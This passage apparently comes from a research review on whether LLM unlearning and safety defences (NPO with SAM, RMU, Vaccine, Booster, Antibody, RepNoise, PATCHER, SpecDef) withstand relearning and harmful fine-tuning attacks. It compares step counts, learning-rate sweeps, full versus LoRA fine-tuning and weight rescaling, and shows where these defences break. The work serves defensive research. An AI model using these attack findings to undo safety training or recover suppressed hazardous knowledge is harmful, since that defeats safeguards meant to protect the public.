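Fan and colleagues also added SAM to RMU and to gradient difference (GradDiff). GradDiff raises prediction error on the text to be forgotten while keeping it low on other text.

| Unlearning method | 20 passages, without SAM | 20 passages, with SAM | 60 passages, without SAM | 60 passages, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
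| NPO | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| RMU | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The min-max argument for SAM assumes that the forget loss is the exact negative of the loss an ordinary attacker minimises. Among the methods here, this is true only of GradDiff. GradDiff also gained the most from SAM after 20 passages, which fits the argument, but after 60 passages NPO had gained just as much. RMU gained the least, perhaps because it changes only three of the model's 32 layers while the attacker can change all of them.

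The SAM model also kept more of its unlearning when the attacker trained on 60 examples of unrelated material, such as news articles or school math problems. The min-max argument doesn't cover this case because the attacker isn't trying to raise the forget loss.

SAM helped less on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning copyrighted text. MUSE measures how much of the forgotten text a model reproduces word for word and how well it answers questions about that text. On BBC news articles, relearning raised the word-for-word score from zero to 56.6 with plain NPO and to 51.5 with SAM. The score before unlearning was 58.3. Fan and colleagues also varied SAM's radius on the Harry Potter books.

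| Training | Knowledge of material to keep | Word-for-word memory after relearning | Knowledge of the books after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 67.0 | 99.6 (no attack) | 58.3 (no attack) |
| NPO alone | 34.7 | 67.5 | 45.3 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.001 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 42.5 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.01 | 35.5 | 58.4 | 38.3 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 23.9 | 53.0 | 40.5 |

Word-for-word memory was slightly easier to restore after unlearning with the smallest radius than after plain NPO. All four unlearned models scored zero on both forgetting measures before the attack, including the one with the largest radius, ρ = 0.1. These scores conflict with Fan and colleagues' claim that the largest radius stops the model from forgetting properly. However, that model also lost about a third of its knowledge of the material it was meant to keep. Its word-for-word memory was the hardest to restore, so part of the apparent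 durability at large radii may come from general damage to the model.

### What the flatness plots can support

Fan and colleagues show flatness only through plots of the loss surface along two random directions. The loss on the forgotten text changes sharply around the plain NPO model and looks much flatter around all five smoothed models. The surfaces for the material to keep look alike across all the models. They infer that durability is closely related to the smoothness of the forget loss.

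The plots show the attacker's loss, though, rather than NPO's forget loss. The paper and its appendices don't give a numerical measure of flatness or rank the five methods by it, so readers can't check whether the flattest model was also the most resistant to relearning.

A single ranking by flatness could not match all the results, because the order of durability depends on the attack. Of the five smoothing methods, weight averaging comes second after 20 passages and last after 60. The rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.05, and without SAM the order of the other four almost reverses. Some of this is noise, since the biology test has roughly 1,275 questions, which gives each score a standard error of more than 0.01, and the scores of those four methods after 60 passages lie between 0.40 and 0.43.

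Random smoothing minimises the average loss under random weight changes, so it should look especially flat on a plot along random directions. But its unlearning was the least durable of the five methods after three epochs of relearning on 20 passages. SAM may have a related weakness. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* notes that SAM with small batches can lower the trace of the Hessian, which random-direction plots reflect, without lowering the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning.

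The closest thing to a trend is in the RMU results. Fan and colleagues compared plain RMU with two versions that applied SAM's weight changes, one to layers 5 to 7 and the other to layers 1 to 7. The loss surface looked slightly smoother in the second model and smoother still in the third, and durability rose in the same order, as the sharpness hypothesis predicts for versions of one model. But there were only three models, the researchers judged flatness by eye, and the total gain in durability after three epochs was 0.05.

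### Flatter, or more thoroughly unlearned?

SAM may have made the models forget more thoroughly, which would slow relearning regardless of the curvature. All six NPO models started near the score expected from random guessing. A model can't do much worse than that on a multiple-choice test, so models with equal scores may assign very different probabilities to the dangerous text. Fine-tuning has to raise that probability more when it starts lower.

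Such a difference is plausible with NPO because its updates fade as the forgotten text becomes improbable. SAM computes each update at nearby weights where the text is more probable, so its updates should fade later and push the model further.

Fan and colleagues' tests with adversarial prompts also suggest that the models differed in more than flatness. Without any change to the weights, these prompts recovered a good deal of knowledge from the plain NPO model and none from the models trained with SAM or random smoothing. Fan and colleagues attribute this to smoothing, which earlier work had linked to resistance against altered inputs. But they also found that plain NPO had barely changed the model's predictions for the first few words of an answer, while the smoothed versions had changed them substantially. More thorough forgetting would explain the resistance to both adversarial prompts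 and relearning. Comparing the models' prediction errors on the forgotten text before relearning would help separate the effects of forgetting and flatness.

### An independent retest counted steps

Rosati and colleagues included NPO, with and without SAM, in their sweep of learning rates. They attacked published checkpoints instead of training their own. The SAM checkpoint was probably *NPO-SAM-WMDP-llama3-8b-instruct* (2025), an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from Fan's research group. They fine-tuned all the weights on 1,020 WMDP biology questions, six per step, and tested the model on 255 others.

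| Learning rate | No unlearning | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 ± 5 | over 510 | over 510 |
| 0.000005 | 30 | 66 ± 11 | 73 ± 11 |
| 0.000008 | 20 | 46 ± 11 | 46 ± 5 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 40 | 43 ± 5 |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 46 ± 25 | 63 ± 11 |

*Mean steps until accuracy exceeded 60%, with the standard deviation over three runs.*

An attacker who picks the best of these learning rates needs an average of 40 steps against NPO and 43 against NPO with SAM. Accuracy is checked every 10 steps, so this difference means that one run out of three lasted one check longer. The largest gap, 17 steps at the highest rate, is about one standard error. Accuracy near 60% on 255 questions also has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a run can cross the threshold early or late by chance.

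SAM made a clearer difference at the lowest learning rate, where neither model broke. After 510 steps, accuracy reached 50.6% with plain NPO and 45.6% with SAM. In another set of runs, apparently at the same rate, the figures were 55.3% and 41.2%. SAM seems to have slowed a weak attack, but an attacker can raise the learning rate.

The choice of unlearning method mattered more than SAM. At a learning rate of 0.00001, GradDiff without smoothing resisted relearning for 70 steps, compared with 43 for NPO with SAM. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, however, GradDiff relearned faster than plain NPO. Because the two tests rank the methods in opposite orders, differences between the checkpoints or the attacks must be large compared with the effect of SAM.

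Rosati and colleagues examined the singular values of these models' weight matrices but didn't measure the Hessian of the forget loss. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix can stretch its input, and they help to set the curvature. In all the defended models, including NPO with SAM, they stayed close to those of the original Llama. If SAM made the checkpoint flatter, a developer could not detect the change by checking singular values, which takes little compute.

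### Why the two tests may disagree

The disagreement is clearer when both tests are on the same scale, where an accuracy of 60% is an unlearning effectiveness of 0.40. In Fan and colleagues' tests, plain NPO had fallen below 0.40 with 40 passages, while the SAM model was still above it with 60, so SAM increased the amount of text needed by more than half. In the retest, SAM increased the number of steps needed by between zero and about 37%.

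The original Zephyr and Llama models differed in how much they knew. During relearning, Zephyr unlearned with plain NPO returned to about 63% accuracy, almost the original model's score, so reaching 60% meant recovering old knowledge. The original Llama scored only about 50%, so the attacker had to restore what unlearning had suppressed and then teach the model more. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the Llama without unlearning took 20 steps to reach 60%, half as many as the NPO model. If SAM protects only suppressed knowledge, the extra learning that every Llama model needs makes SAM's relative effect on the step counts smaller.

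The training data may also matter. Fan and colleagues' attacker used passages about biology, whereas Rosati and colleagues' attacker used questions in the same format as the test. Training on questions teaches the model how to answer as well as what to answer, and a defence that resists relearning from passages may do little to prevent this. By step 40 of the retest, the model had also been trained on 240 questions, four times as many examples as in Fan and colleagues' largest attack.

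The original experiments must have used a higher learning rate than the retest's lowest, unless Zephyr relearns far more easily than Llama. Fan and colleagues give neither the learning rate nor the batch size of their attacks, but their attacker restored plain NPO with 40 passages, which is at most 40 steps. The retest's lowest rate had not broken NPO after 510 steps. A low learning rate would otherwise be the simplest explanation for the original result, since the retest found its clearest benefit at its lowest rate.

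The retest's schedule may also have understated the gain. Rosati and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of each run, or about 51 steps, and many models broke before it reached its peak. In this phase, the sum of the learning rates applied so far grows with the square of the number of steps, so a model that can withstand twice that sum lasts only about 41% more steps. By this measure, a model that lasts 43 steps instead of 40 withstands about 16% more training rather than 8%, which is still well short of the original result.

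For each pairing, both teams compared one SAM checkpoint with one non-SAM checkpoint. Repeating the attack with different data or random seeds measures how much the attack varies, but not how much two NPO models trained the same way would differ. That difference between models could alone explain a gap of a few steps. The retest is better evidence about steps-to-break because it swept the learning rate and came from a separate team, but it covers only one pair of models.

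### Sharpness-aware unlearning of hallucinations

Later work has mostly built on the original result without retesting it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, repeats the claimed link between SAM and robustness and the min-max argument for it.

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses unlearning to stop models that describe images from mentioning objects that aren't there. Its method, SARE, takes EFUF, an existing unlearning method for such hallucinations, and applies SAM to the part of the loss that suppresses them. The attacker fine-tunes on 60, 100 or 140 of the original hallucinated examples, or uses LoRA on about 10,000 samples from the original training data.

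| Model and method | No attack | 60 examples | 100 examples | 140 examples | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, EFUF | 41.8% | 45.8% | 46.5% | 48.9% | 48.2% |
| LLaVA, SARE | 34.4% | 34.6% | 35.4% | 34.6% | 37.9% |
| mPLUG-Owl, EFUF | 43.6% | 50.5% | 55.2% | 59.1% | 58.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl, SARE | 37.3% | 42.3% | 44.9% | 45.8% | 47.2% |

*Share of captions that mention an object missing from the image. Before unlearning, the figures were 49.4% for LLaVA and 69.6% for mPLUG-Owl.*

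SARE started with fewer hallucinations than EFUF, and its rate also rose less with further training. After 140 examples, the rate on mPLUG-Owl had risen by 15.5 percentage points with EFUF and by 8.5 with SARE. On LLaVA, it had risen by 7.1 points with EFUF and hardly at all with SARE. These results support SAM as a defence against small amounts of further training, including accidental training. However, they don't include a sweep of learning rates or a count of steps, and hallucinating objects in images is a very different behaviour from giving dangerous instructions.

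These results also can't show that flatness was responsible. Fang and colleagues considered exact sharpness too computationally demanding to calculate for models with seven billion weights, so they used the deterioration under relearning and LoRA as a stand-in. That makes the argument circular, because a model that deteriorates less then counts as flatter by definition.

An approximate measurement of sharpness would have taken almost no extra compute. SAM already evaluates the loss at the shifted weights at every training step, and subtracting the loss at the unshifted weights gives a perturbation-based sharpness. Fang and colleagues also trained only the layers that connect the image encoder to the language model, so there were far fewer than seven billion weights to consider.

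Durability is also hard to attribute to flatness because changing the radius ρ changes how much the model forgets, as well as how flat its loss may be. In their test of different radii, LLaVA's hallucination rate before any attack was 44.0% at ρ = 0.01, 29.1% at 0.05, 29.5% at 0.10 and 50.2% at 0.15, which is no better than without unlearning. A study that used ρ to vary sharpness would have to correct for these different starting points.

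### An explanation without flatness

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation based on the model's internal activity instead of its loss surface. When a model reads text, its activity varies widely along a few directions (the dominant components) and only slightly along many others (the minor components). The paper finds that existing unlearning methods mainly alter the dominant components, that relearning easily reverses those changes, and that changes to the minor components are harder to reverse.

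An unlearning method built to target the minor components let attackers recover less knowledge than existing methods did, in tests on data that included hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions. If resistance to relearning depends on which components unlearning changes, two models with equally flat forget losses could relearn at very different speeds. This explanation may overlap with the one based on flatness, since SAM could owe some of its benefit to shifting more of the change into minor components. Testing that would require measuring both the sharpness and the altered components of the same models before attacking them.

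## Why can a defence flatten the loss and last no longer?

A defence can flatten a loss and last no longer because the flat region may be too small, belong to the wrong loss or leave out the directions an attacker uses. The defence may also have looked durable only because its developers tested it against a weak attack. Five defences meant to preserve refusals either aim at flatness or seem to produce it. Nobody measured the curvature of the refusal loss in the tests described here, so the evidence comes from slopes, step counts and the share of harmful answers after an attack.

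### What each defence flattens

Vaccine flattens the refusal loss, but against changes in the model's hidden activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) instead of its weights. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, found that fine-tuning shifts these activations even on the prompts used for safety training, and that the shift grows with the share of harmful data. They therefore train the model to keep refusing under the worst shift ε of total length ρ:

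min over w of { max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ(w, ε) },

where w is the weights and ℓ(w, ε) is the refusal loss after adding ε to the activations. As in SAM, one gradient gives an approximate answer. Layer l receives the shift ρg_l/‖g‖, where g_l is the gradient of the refusal loss with respect to that layer's activations and g joins the gradients of all the layers.

Vaccine limits the damage from a shift of a given length in a layer's output, but it does not limit how far a weight change shifts that output. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, changing W by ΔW shifts the output by ΔW·x. A weight change of length 0.01 can therefore shift the output by 0.1 when the input has length 10, and by 1 when the input has length 100.

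*Targeted Vaccine* (2024) flattens the same loss but shifts the activations of only selected layers, which takes less GPU memory than storing shifts for every layer.

Booster flattens the attacker's loss. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, minimise

f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − αu)],

where f is the refusal loss, h is the prediction error on harmful answers, and u is the gradient of h scaled to length 1. The bracket is the drop in the attacker's loss after one trial step of length α, and λ sets how much that drop counts. For small α, the drop is about α times the slope, so Booster looks for a gentle slope, as BECON does. Differentiating the bracket exactly would require the Hessian H of h. Huang and colleagues avoid this by treating u as constant, which leaves ∇h(w) − ∇h(w − αu). For small α this is about αHu, the gradient of α‖∇h‖, so the shortcut still reduces the slope.

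*Antibody* uses nearly the same term, with a radius of 0.1. If λ is constant, its flatness update is the same as Booster's. Antibody instead recalculates λ at every training step as

λ = max(0, 5 − s·a/‖s‖²),

where s is the gradient of the flatness term and a is the gradient of the refusal loss. Flatness therefore counts for more when refusal training pulls against it. Using this adaptive λ in Booster reduced harmful answers after fine-tuning on news classification from 15.9% to 9.0%.

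Antibody also measures the slope before fine-tuning. Harmful examples produced smaller gradients in its model than in one with ordinary safety training, and smaller gradients than harmless examples did. These results confirm that the slope is gentle at the released weights, but they give little information about curvature.

RepNoise aims to scramble the model's activations on harmful text, not to flatten a loss. Rosati and colleagues infer that it makes the attacker's loss locally flat, partly from how the defended model responds when they rescale its weights. Rosati also led the work on RepNoise.

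| Defence | Loss it flattens | Change it guards against | Slope measurement | Durability in later tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Refusal loss | Shifts in activations, all layers | | Mostly no better than ordinary safety training |
| Targeted Vaccine | Refusal loss | Shifts in activations, selected layers | | |
| Booster | Attacker's loss | One step in the weights | | Better under LoRA, about equal when the attacker trains all the weights |
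| RepNoise | Attacker's loss, by inference | | Gradient size during attacks | Much better at the lowest learning rate, 1.6 to 2.3 times as many steps at higher ones |
| Antibody | Attacker's loss | One step in the weights | Gradient size before fine-tuning | |

*Later tests exclude those in the paper that introduced each defence.*

### Later tests found smaller gains

The Vaccine paper reports that its method lowered the share of harmful answers by up to 9.8% compared with ordinary safety training. The Booster paper reports average harmfulness scores up to 17.3% lower than Vaccine's and up to 20.1% lower than RepNoise's.

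*Antibody* retested Vaccine and Booster with LoRA attacks in which 20% of the data was harmful. It built separate datasets for safety training, attack and evaluation because it found overlaps in earlier papers' data.

| Model | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 31.6% | 35.8% | 13.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 26.5% | 25.5% | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 37.6% | 47.2% | 23.3% | 4.7% |

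*Harmful answers after the attack, averaged over three fine-tuning tasks.*

Booster kept its advantage on the cleaner data, while Vaccine did worse than ordinary safety training on two of the three models. Flatness explains only part of Antibody's low figures. In a separate test on mathematics problems, its flatness term alone cut harmful answers from 23.9% to 13.0%. Giving suspicious examples less weight during fine-tuning lowered that to 4.4%, and adding a term that rewards refusals lowered it to 1.2%.

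Vaccine did help when there was little harmful data. On the same mathematics task, with 5% harmful data, 7.2% of the Vaccine model's answers were harmful, compared with 10.7% after ordinary safety training. At 15% harmful data the two were about equal, and at 25% Vaccine was slightly worse. This may explain the more favourable result in *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used 10% harmful data and found that models trained with Vaccine or RepNoise still became harmful, but more slowly than an undefended model. Tiansheng Huang co-wrote *Panacea*, Vaccine and Booster.

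Booster's advantage disappeared when the attacker trained all the weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 2,000 steps on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful data. The table also includes PATCHER, the paper's proposed defence.

| Source of the harmful data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster | PATCHER |
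|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 72.6% | 57.4% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 78.5% | 68.2% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 84.5% | 77.7% | 71.4% |

*AdvBench requests that received a fully harmful answer after the attack.*

Across these and two other sets of test questions, Vaccine never beat ordinary safety training, and Booster did so in three of nine comparisons, by at most 3.2 points. The developers of a rival defence ran these tests, so independent confirmation would be useful. But they used five random seeds, and Hossain and colleagues also found that Booster's gains disappeared under a strong attack.

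### RepNoise at low and high learning rates

RepNoise is the clearest example of a defence whose durability depends on a weak attack, because the same checkpoint held or broke depending on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.000001, it was still unbroken after 2,597 steps, while the undefended model broke after 293. At 0.00003, it lasted only 63 steps, compared with 40 for the undefended model. At the three rates in between, it lasted about twice as long as the undefended model. When Rosati and colleagues retrained it on hazardous biology, it held for all 510 steps at the lowest rate but broke within about 40 at every higher one. NPO with SAM behaved similarly.

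Lack of time alone doesn't explain why the slow attack failed to break RepNoise. After 2,597 steps, only 9.8% of RepNoise's answers were harmful, compared with 58% for TAR, which was about to cross the threshold. The sum of the learning rates over all steps roughly measures how much training an attack applies. The rate rises over the first tenth of each run and, on the usual linear schedule, then falls to zero, so the slow attack's total was about 0.0013. The attack with a learning rate of 0.000005 broke RepNoise at a total of only about 0.00045. If RepNoise merely increased the distance to harmful behaviour, the slow attack should have had enough training to get there.

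When RepNoise held, the gradient shrank until the loss stopped changing, so harmful fine-tuning seems to have stalled. Rosati and colleagues also found that defended models often start with larger gradients than the base model, so a small gradient at release can't be the general explanation for their resistance.

The defences left the singular values of the weight matrices almost unchanged, so Rosati and colleagues suggest that signals from harmful text now run along directions that the matrices barely amplify. For example, a matrix might stretch one direction tenfold and shrink another to a tenth. If a defence moves the signals from harmful text from the first direction to the second, the attacker's loss can become much flatter even though the matrix stays the same. Signals from other text can still run along the first direction, which would explain why some defended models learn unrelated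 tasks normally.

This kind of flatness stops an attacker only if the learning rate needed to cross the flat region makes training unstable elsewhere in the model. For RepNoise, learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.00003 were high enough to cross the flat region and low enough to keep training stable. Rosati and colleagues also report that stronger attacks quickly undo most of the defences they tested.

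The undefended model may not be the same base model that RepNoise was applied to. The results table lists it as Llama-3.1-8B, the text lists it as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the paper specifies only that the defended checkpoints use one or the other. Any mismatch is probably minor, because the two undefended models broke within about six steps of each other at every learning rate in the biology tests.

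The length of the runs is a bigger problem. The paper describes 6,000 examples in batches of six, which makes 1,000 steps, yet RepNoise trained for 2,597. If the undefended model trained for 1,000 steps, its learning rate rose over the first 100 steps and RepNoise's over about 260. At a peak learning rate of 0.00003, the learning rate summed over all steps before the model broke would be almost the same for both, 0.00024 for the undefended model and 0.00023 for RepNoise. RepNoise would have lasted 23 steps longer only because its learning rate rose more slowly, and the defence would have added nothing. If the runs were equally long, RepNoise withstood about 2.5 times as much training by the same measure.

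### A radius of two steps

Antibody trains against weight changes within a radius of 0.1, but the attack moves the weights much further. Suppose Antibody's LoRA adapters sit on the four attention matrices in each layer of Llama-2-7B, giving about 34 million trainable weights. At the attack's learning rate of 0.00001, a full-size Adam step has a length of about 0.06, so two steps in the same direction exceed the radius. The standard attack takes 1,250 steps. Even if their directions were unrelated, they would move the weights about 1 to 2, or ten to twenty times the radius.

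Vaccine's radius, ρ, is a distance between activations, so the same comparison isn't possible. One would have to run the attack, measure how far the activations drift and compare that distance with ρ.

PATCHER provides some evidence that it helps to train for refusal at a greater distance from the current weights. It simulates an attack, records the total change in the weights, δ, and then trains the model to refuse both at its current weights θ and at θ + δ. This is meant to keep the refusal loss low at the distance and in the direction of an actual attack. To save computation, PATCHER reuses each δ for up to 1,000 training steps. Simulating 50 attack steps gave little protection. Protection improved quickly as the number rose to 300, then levelled off.

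PATCHER also appears to have flattened the refusal loss along the attack's path. By the later rounds of training, simulated attacks raised this loss more slowly than in a model with ordinary safety training. This is the best example here of flatness and durability improving together, but the paper only compares loss curves and reports no sharpness value.

The paper explains the benefit with an upper limit on the relative error in the defender's gradient, which is approximately

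η[M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)].

Here η is the learning rate, M₋ and M₊ are the maximum curvatures of the attacker's loss and the refusal loss, and G limits the ratio of their slopes. T_train and T_test are the numbers of steps in the simulated and real attacks. The real attack lasted 2,000 steps, so raising T_train from 50 to 300 reduces the difference between T_test and T_train by only 13%, from 1,950 to 1,700, which seems too little to explain the improvement. A longer simulated attack may help mainly because it gives a better estimate of the direction the attacker will take.

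A multi-step simulation isn't enough by itself either. TAR also uses one, but in the same tests a model defended with TAR gave fully harmful answers to 91% of AdvBench requests after the attack using BeaverTails data. Antibody's flatness term, by contrast, nearly halved harmful answers with a radius of only two steps. The small radius is a weakness, but it doesn't explain all the results.

### The attacker's data may differ from the defender's

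Vaccine doesn't act directly on the attacker's loss, which may be why it did worse than Booster. Wang and colleagues tracked the loss on harmful answers during fine-tuning. The loss started at a different level for each defence, but it kept falling for Vaccine and RepNoise, as it did for the undefended model.

A defence can flatten the attacker's loss only on the harmful examples its developer has. PATCHER used BeaverTails for its simulated attacks. Compared with ordinary safety training, PATCHER cut harmful answers on AdvBench by 38 percentage points when the attacker also used BeaverTails, but by only 5 points when the attacker used Toxic-DPO. Both attacks had the same number of steps, learning rate and share of harmful data.

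Booster also protects a model less when the developer has less training data. After the standard attack on the mathematics task, 9.1% of the defended model's answers were harmful when the developer's training set had 4,972 harmful prompts, and 43.5% were harmful when it had 1,000. The smaller set also contained fewer refusals to learn from, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flatness.

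### Flat in too few directions

The LoRA versions of Booster and Antibody flatten the loss only in the adapter weights. On the assumption above, the adapters have 34 million weights, in a model with seven billion. An attacker who trains the whole model can therefore change it in directions where the defence never flattened the loss. This fits Booster's results, which were good against LoRA but no better than ordinary safety training against full fine-tuning. However, the two tests also used different models and amounts of training, so they don't prove this explanation. A direct test would attack the same Booster checkpoint with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

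Flatness in random directions is even less useful. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that Qwen2.5-7B had a higher VISAGE score, a measure of this flatness, with Vaccine than after ordinary fine-tuning. But on the slightly older Qwen2-7B, Vaccine reduced the rate of harmful answers after an attack by only one percentage point.

Random noise can have the opposite effect to an attack. When Wang and colleagues added noise to models that had already undergone harmful fine-tuning, it raised the loss on harmful answers and made the models less harmful, though it also damaged their performance on the task they had learned. A model that keeps refusing under random noise may therefore still comply with harmful requests after an attacker fine-tunes it to lower the loss on harmful answers.

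### A gentle slope delays the attack

A small gradient at the released weights slows the first steps but need not slow the later ones. Suppose the attacker uses plain gradient descent, and the slope of the attacker's loss doubles every 100 steps as the weights leave a plateau. A model that starts with a slope one-tenth as steep takes about 330 steps to reach the other model's starting slope, then follows the same course. Adam shortens this delay because it rescales small gradients. Antibody acknowledges that small harmful gradients can accumulate, which is one reason its method also intervenes during fine-tuning.

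Booster's results look like such a delay. In Antibody's retest on mathematics data with 20% harmful examples, a model defended with Booster gave harmful answers 1.6% of the time after about 630 steps on 500 examples. This rate rose to 9.1% after 1,250 steps on 1,000 examples, 31.8% after about 1,900 on 1,500, and 44.5% after about 3,100 on 2,500. The longer attacks also used more distinct harmful examples, so the number of steps may not be the only cause. Still, a test with only 500 examples would have made Booster look highly resistant.

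### The defenders' replies

Vaccine, Booster and Antibody were designed for a different setting, in which a company keeps the weights and fine-tunes the model on data that customers upload. The customer can't choose the learning rate or train all the weights, so some of the failures above wouldn't arise. Antibody depends on the company's control because part of its protection works during fine-tuning. The Antibody paper acknowledges that the method isn't robust to high learning rates. In its tests, harmful answers began to rise sharply at a rate of 0.0001.

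But the customer still chooses the data. Booster's share of harmful answers rose from 1.6% to 44.5% because the customer uploaded more examples, with LoRA, a fixed learning rate and a fixed share of harmful data. The company could train for fewer epochs, but customers with harmless data would then benefit less from the service.

In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues also reply that the reported failures of RepNoise and TAR concern corner cases. They argue that research on such defences is still necessary, but concede that the defences may face more sophisticated and less predictable attacks. However, the learning rates that broke RepNoise are hard to call corner cases. RepNoise failed at every tested rate from 0.000005 upwards, and the full fine-tuning tests on mathematics problems used 0.00001. RepNoise may well help when someone fine-tunes at 0.000001, but a developer who publishes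 the weights can't control which rate others use.

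## What happens to sharpness and attack speed when the weights are rescaled?

Rescaling the weights can make a safety loss as sharp as desired without changing any of the model's outputs, and it can also change how many steps an attack needs. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the effect on sharpness in networks with ReLU activations, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every output the same. But it changes the Hessian, and a large enough factor can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. The paper concluded that the usual measures of sharpness could not explain why some models generalise better to new data.

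### Two weights and one output

A model with two weights shows what this means for an attack. Its output is f = ab, an output of 1 means that it refuses, and its safety loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair of weights with ab = 1 refuses perfectly. At any such pair, the Hessian has b² and a² on the diagonal and 1 in the other two places, so its eigenvalues are 0 and

λ = a² + b².

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Adaptive sharpness, which measures each weight's change relative to its size, is 2 at both points. It multiplies each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights involved, which makes all four entries equal to 1.

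Now suppose an attacker trains the output towards 0 with the loss ½(ab)², and the model counts as broken once the output falls to 0.5. A small step of gradient descent with learning rate η lowers the output by about η(a² + b²)ab. The first step from (10, 0.1) therefore lowers the output about 50 times as much as the first step from (1, 1).

| Attack | Steps from (1, 1) | Steps from (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
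| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.001 | 500 | 7 |
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.03 | 17 | overshoots |
| Gradient descent, learning rate fitted to each model | 1 | 1 |
| Each weight moves 0.001 per step | 293 | 50 |

At a learning rate of 0.001, the gap grows from 50-fold to about 70-fold because both weights shrink in the balanced model, which slows its attacker, while the weight a stays near 10 in the rescaled one. At 0.03, the same rescaling hinders the attack, which still works on the balanced model but makes the rescaled model's output jump from 1 to −2 and then to 4. An attacker who sets the learning rate to the inverse of the largest curvature of the attacker's loss breaks either model in one step. The attack in the last row imitates Adam's nearly constant step size, and rescaling speeds it up only about sixfold.

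Dinh and colleagues' result is a serious objection to using sharpness to predict generalization. How well a model handles new data depends only on its outputs, so a measure that changes while the outputs stay the same must be measuring something irrelevant. But steps-to-break also depends on the weights. An attacker who always uses a learning rate of 0.001 breaks the sharper copy sooner, which ordinary sharpness predicts and adaptive sharpness does not.

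But a measure that changes with the scale of the weights is easy to manipulate. A developer with the weights (10, 0.1) could release (1, 1) instead, report a fiftyfold drop in sharpness and show that a fixed attack now takes 500 steps. The attacker could rescale the model back or just raise the learning rate.

Adaptive sharpness can also be manipulated, because it is invariant to only some of the weight changes that preserve outputs. Suppose a model has two lists of two weights, a and b, and outputs a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. If both lists are (1, 0), the output is 1. Rotating both by 45 degrees turns each into (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the output at 1. Ordinary sharpness stays at 2 and gradient descent runs at the same speed, but adaptive sharpness falls from 2 to 1. With n weights in each list, a rotation that makes the weights in each list equal lowers it to 2/n. The same kind of rotation is possible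 in a transformer wherever one matrix directly follows another, as with the value and output matrices of an attention head.

### Raising the curvature on purpose

Rosati and colleagues use this freedom as a defence in SpecDef (spectral deformation). They aim to make the model so sharp that training diverges at any learning rate large enough for the model to learn anything.

Their method starts from a link between the Hessian and the weight matrices. Take a chain of three weights with output f = cbax, where x is the input. Changing a and c together has an effect proportional to bx, so multiplying b by 1,000 multiplies this part of the curvature by 1,000. In a real network, a block of the Hessian that describes how two layers interact can be a product ABC, where B is the weight matrix of some other layer and A and C depend on the rest of the network. Rosati and colleagues prove that

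σ₁(H) ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(B) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂.

Here σ₁(H) is the largest singular value of the Hessian, which equals the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and σ₁(B) is the most that B can stretch any input. σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of A and C, which one can choose to make the bound as strong as possible. The cosines measure how well the directions each matrix stretches line up with those of its neighbours. The proof uses only the facts that a matrix stretches at least as much as any block inside it and that a product of well-aligned matrices stretches nearly as much as its factors do together.

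If a cosine is zero, the bound guarantees nothing, however large B becomes. The bound applies to the size of the curvature, not its sign, so the loss could curve downward along the sharp direction.

Alignment matters a good deal in practice. Rosati and colleagues rescaled one matrix at a time by a factor of 10,000 and then subjected the model to harmful fine-tuning. Its harmfulness score afterward was 0.001 when they had rescaled the attention output matrix in a late layer, but 0.56 when they had rescaled a feed-forward matrix in a middle layer. A developer who knew only the largest singular value would have expected similar scores.

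SpecDef keeps the outputs the same by splitting a layer into two. Any weight matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate and reflect and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by α and inserts an extra linear layer that divides the same directions by α, so the product of the two layers is the original matrix. For example, if α is 1,000, a singular value of 15 becomes 15,000, and the extra layer then divides that direction by 1,000. The two layers behave like a and b in the two-weight model, which has a sharpness of about one million at (1,000, 0.001).

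Rescaling left the outputs of 8-billion-weight Llama models almost the same. Even with α at one billion, scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests changed by at most one percentage point. Rescaling ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took under 15 seconds.

The defence depends on rounding as well as sharpness. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about 0.000001, where updates become numerically ineffective. Sharpness sets the highest stable rate, so if α is large enough to push that maximum below 0.000001, the attack fails at every rate. Exact arithmetic would impose no minimum rate, and in the two-weight model a small enough rate always succeeds quickly.

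### Moderate rescaling helps the attacker

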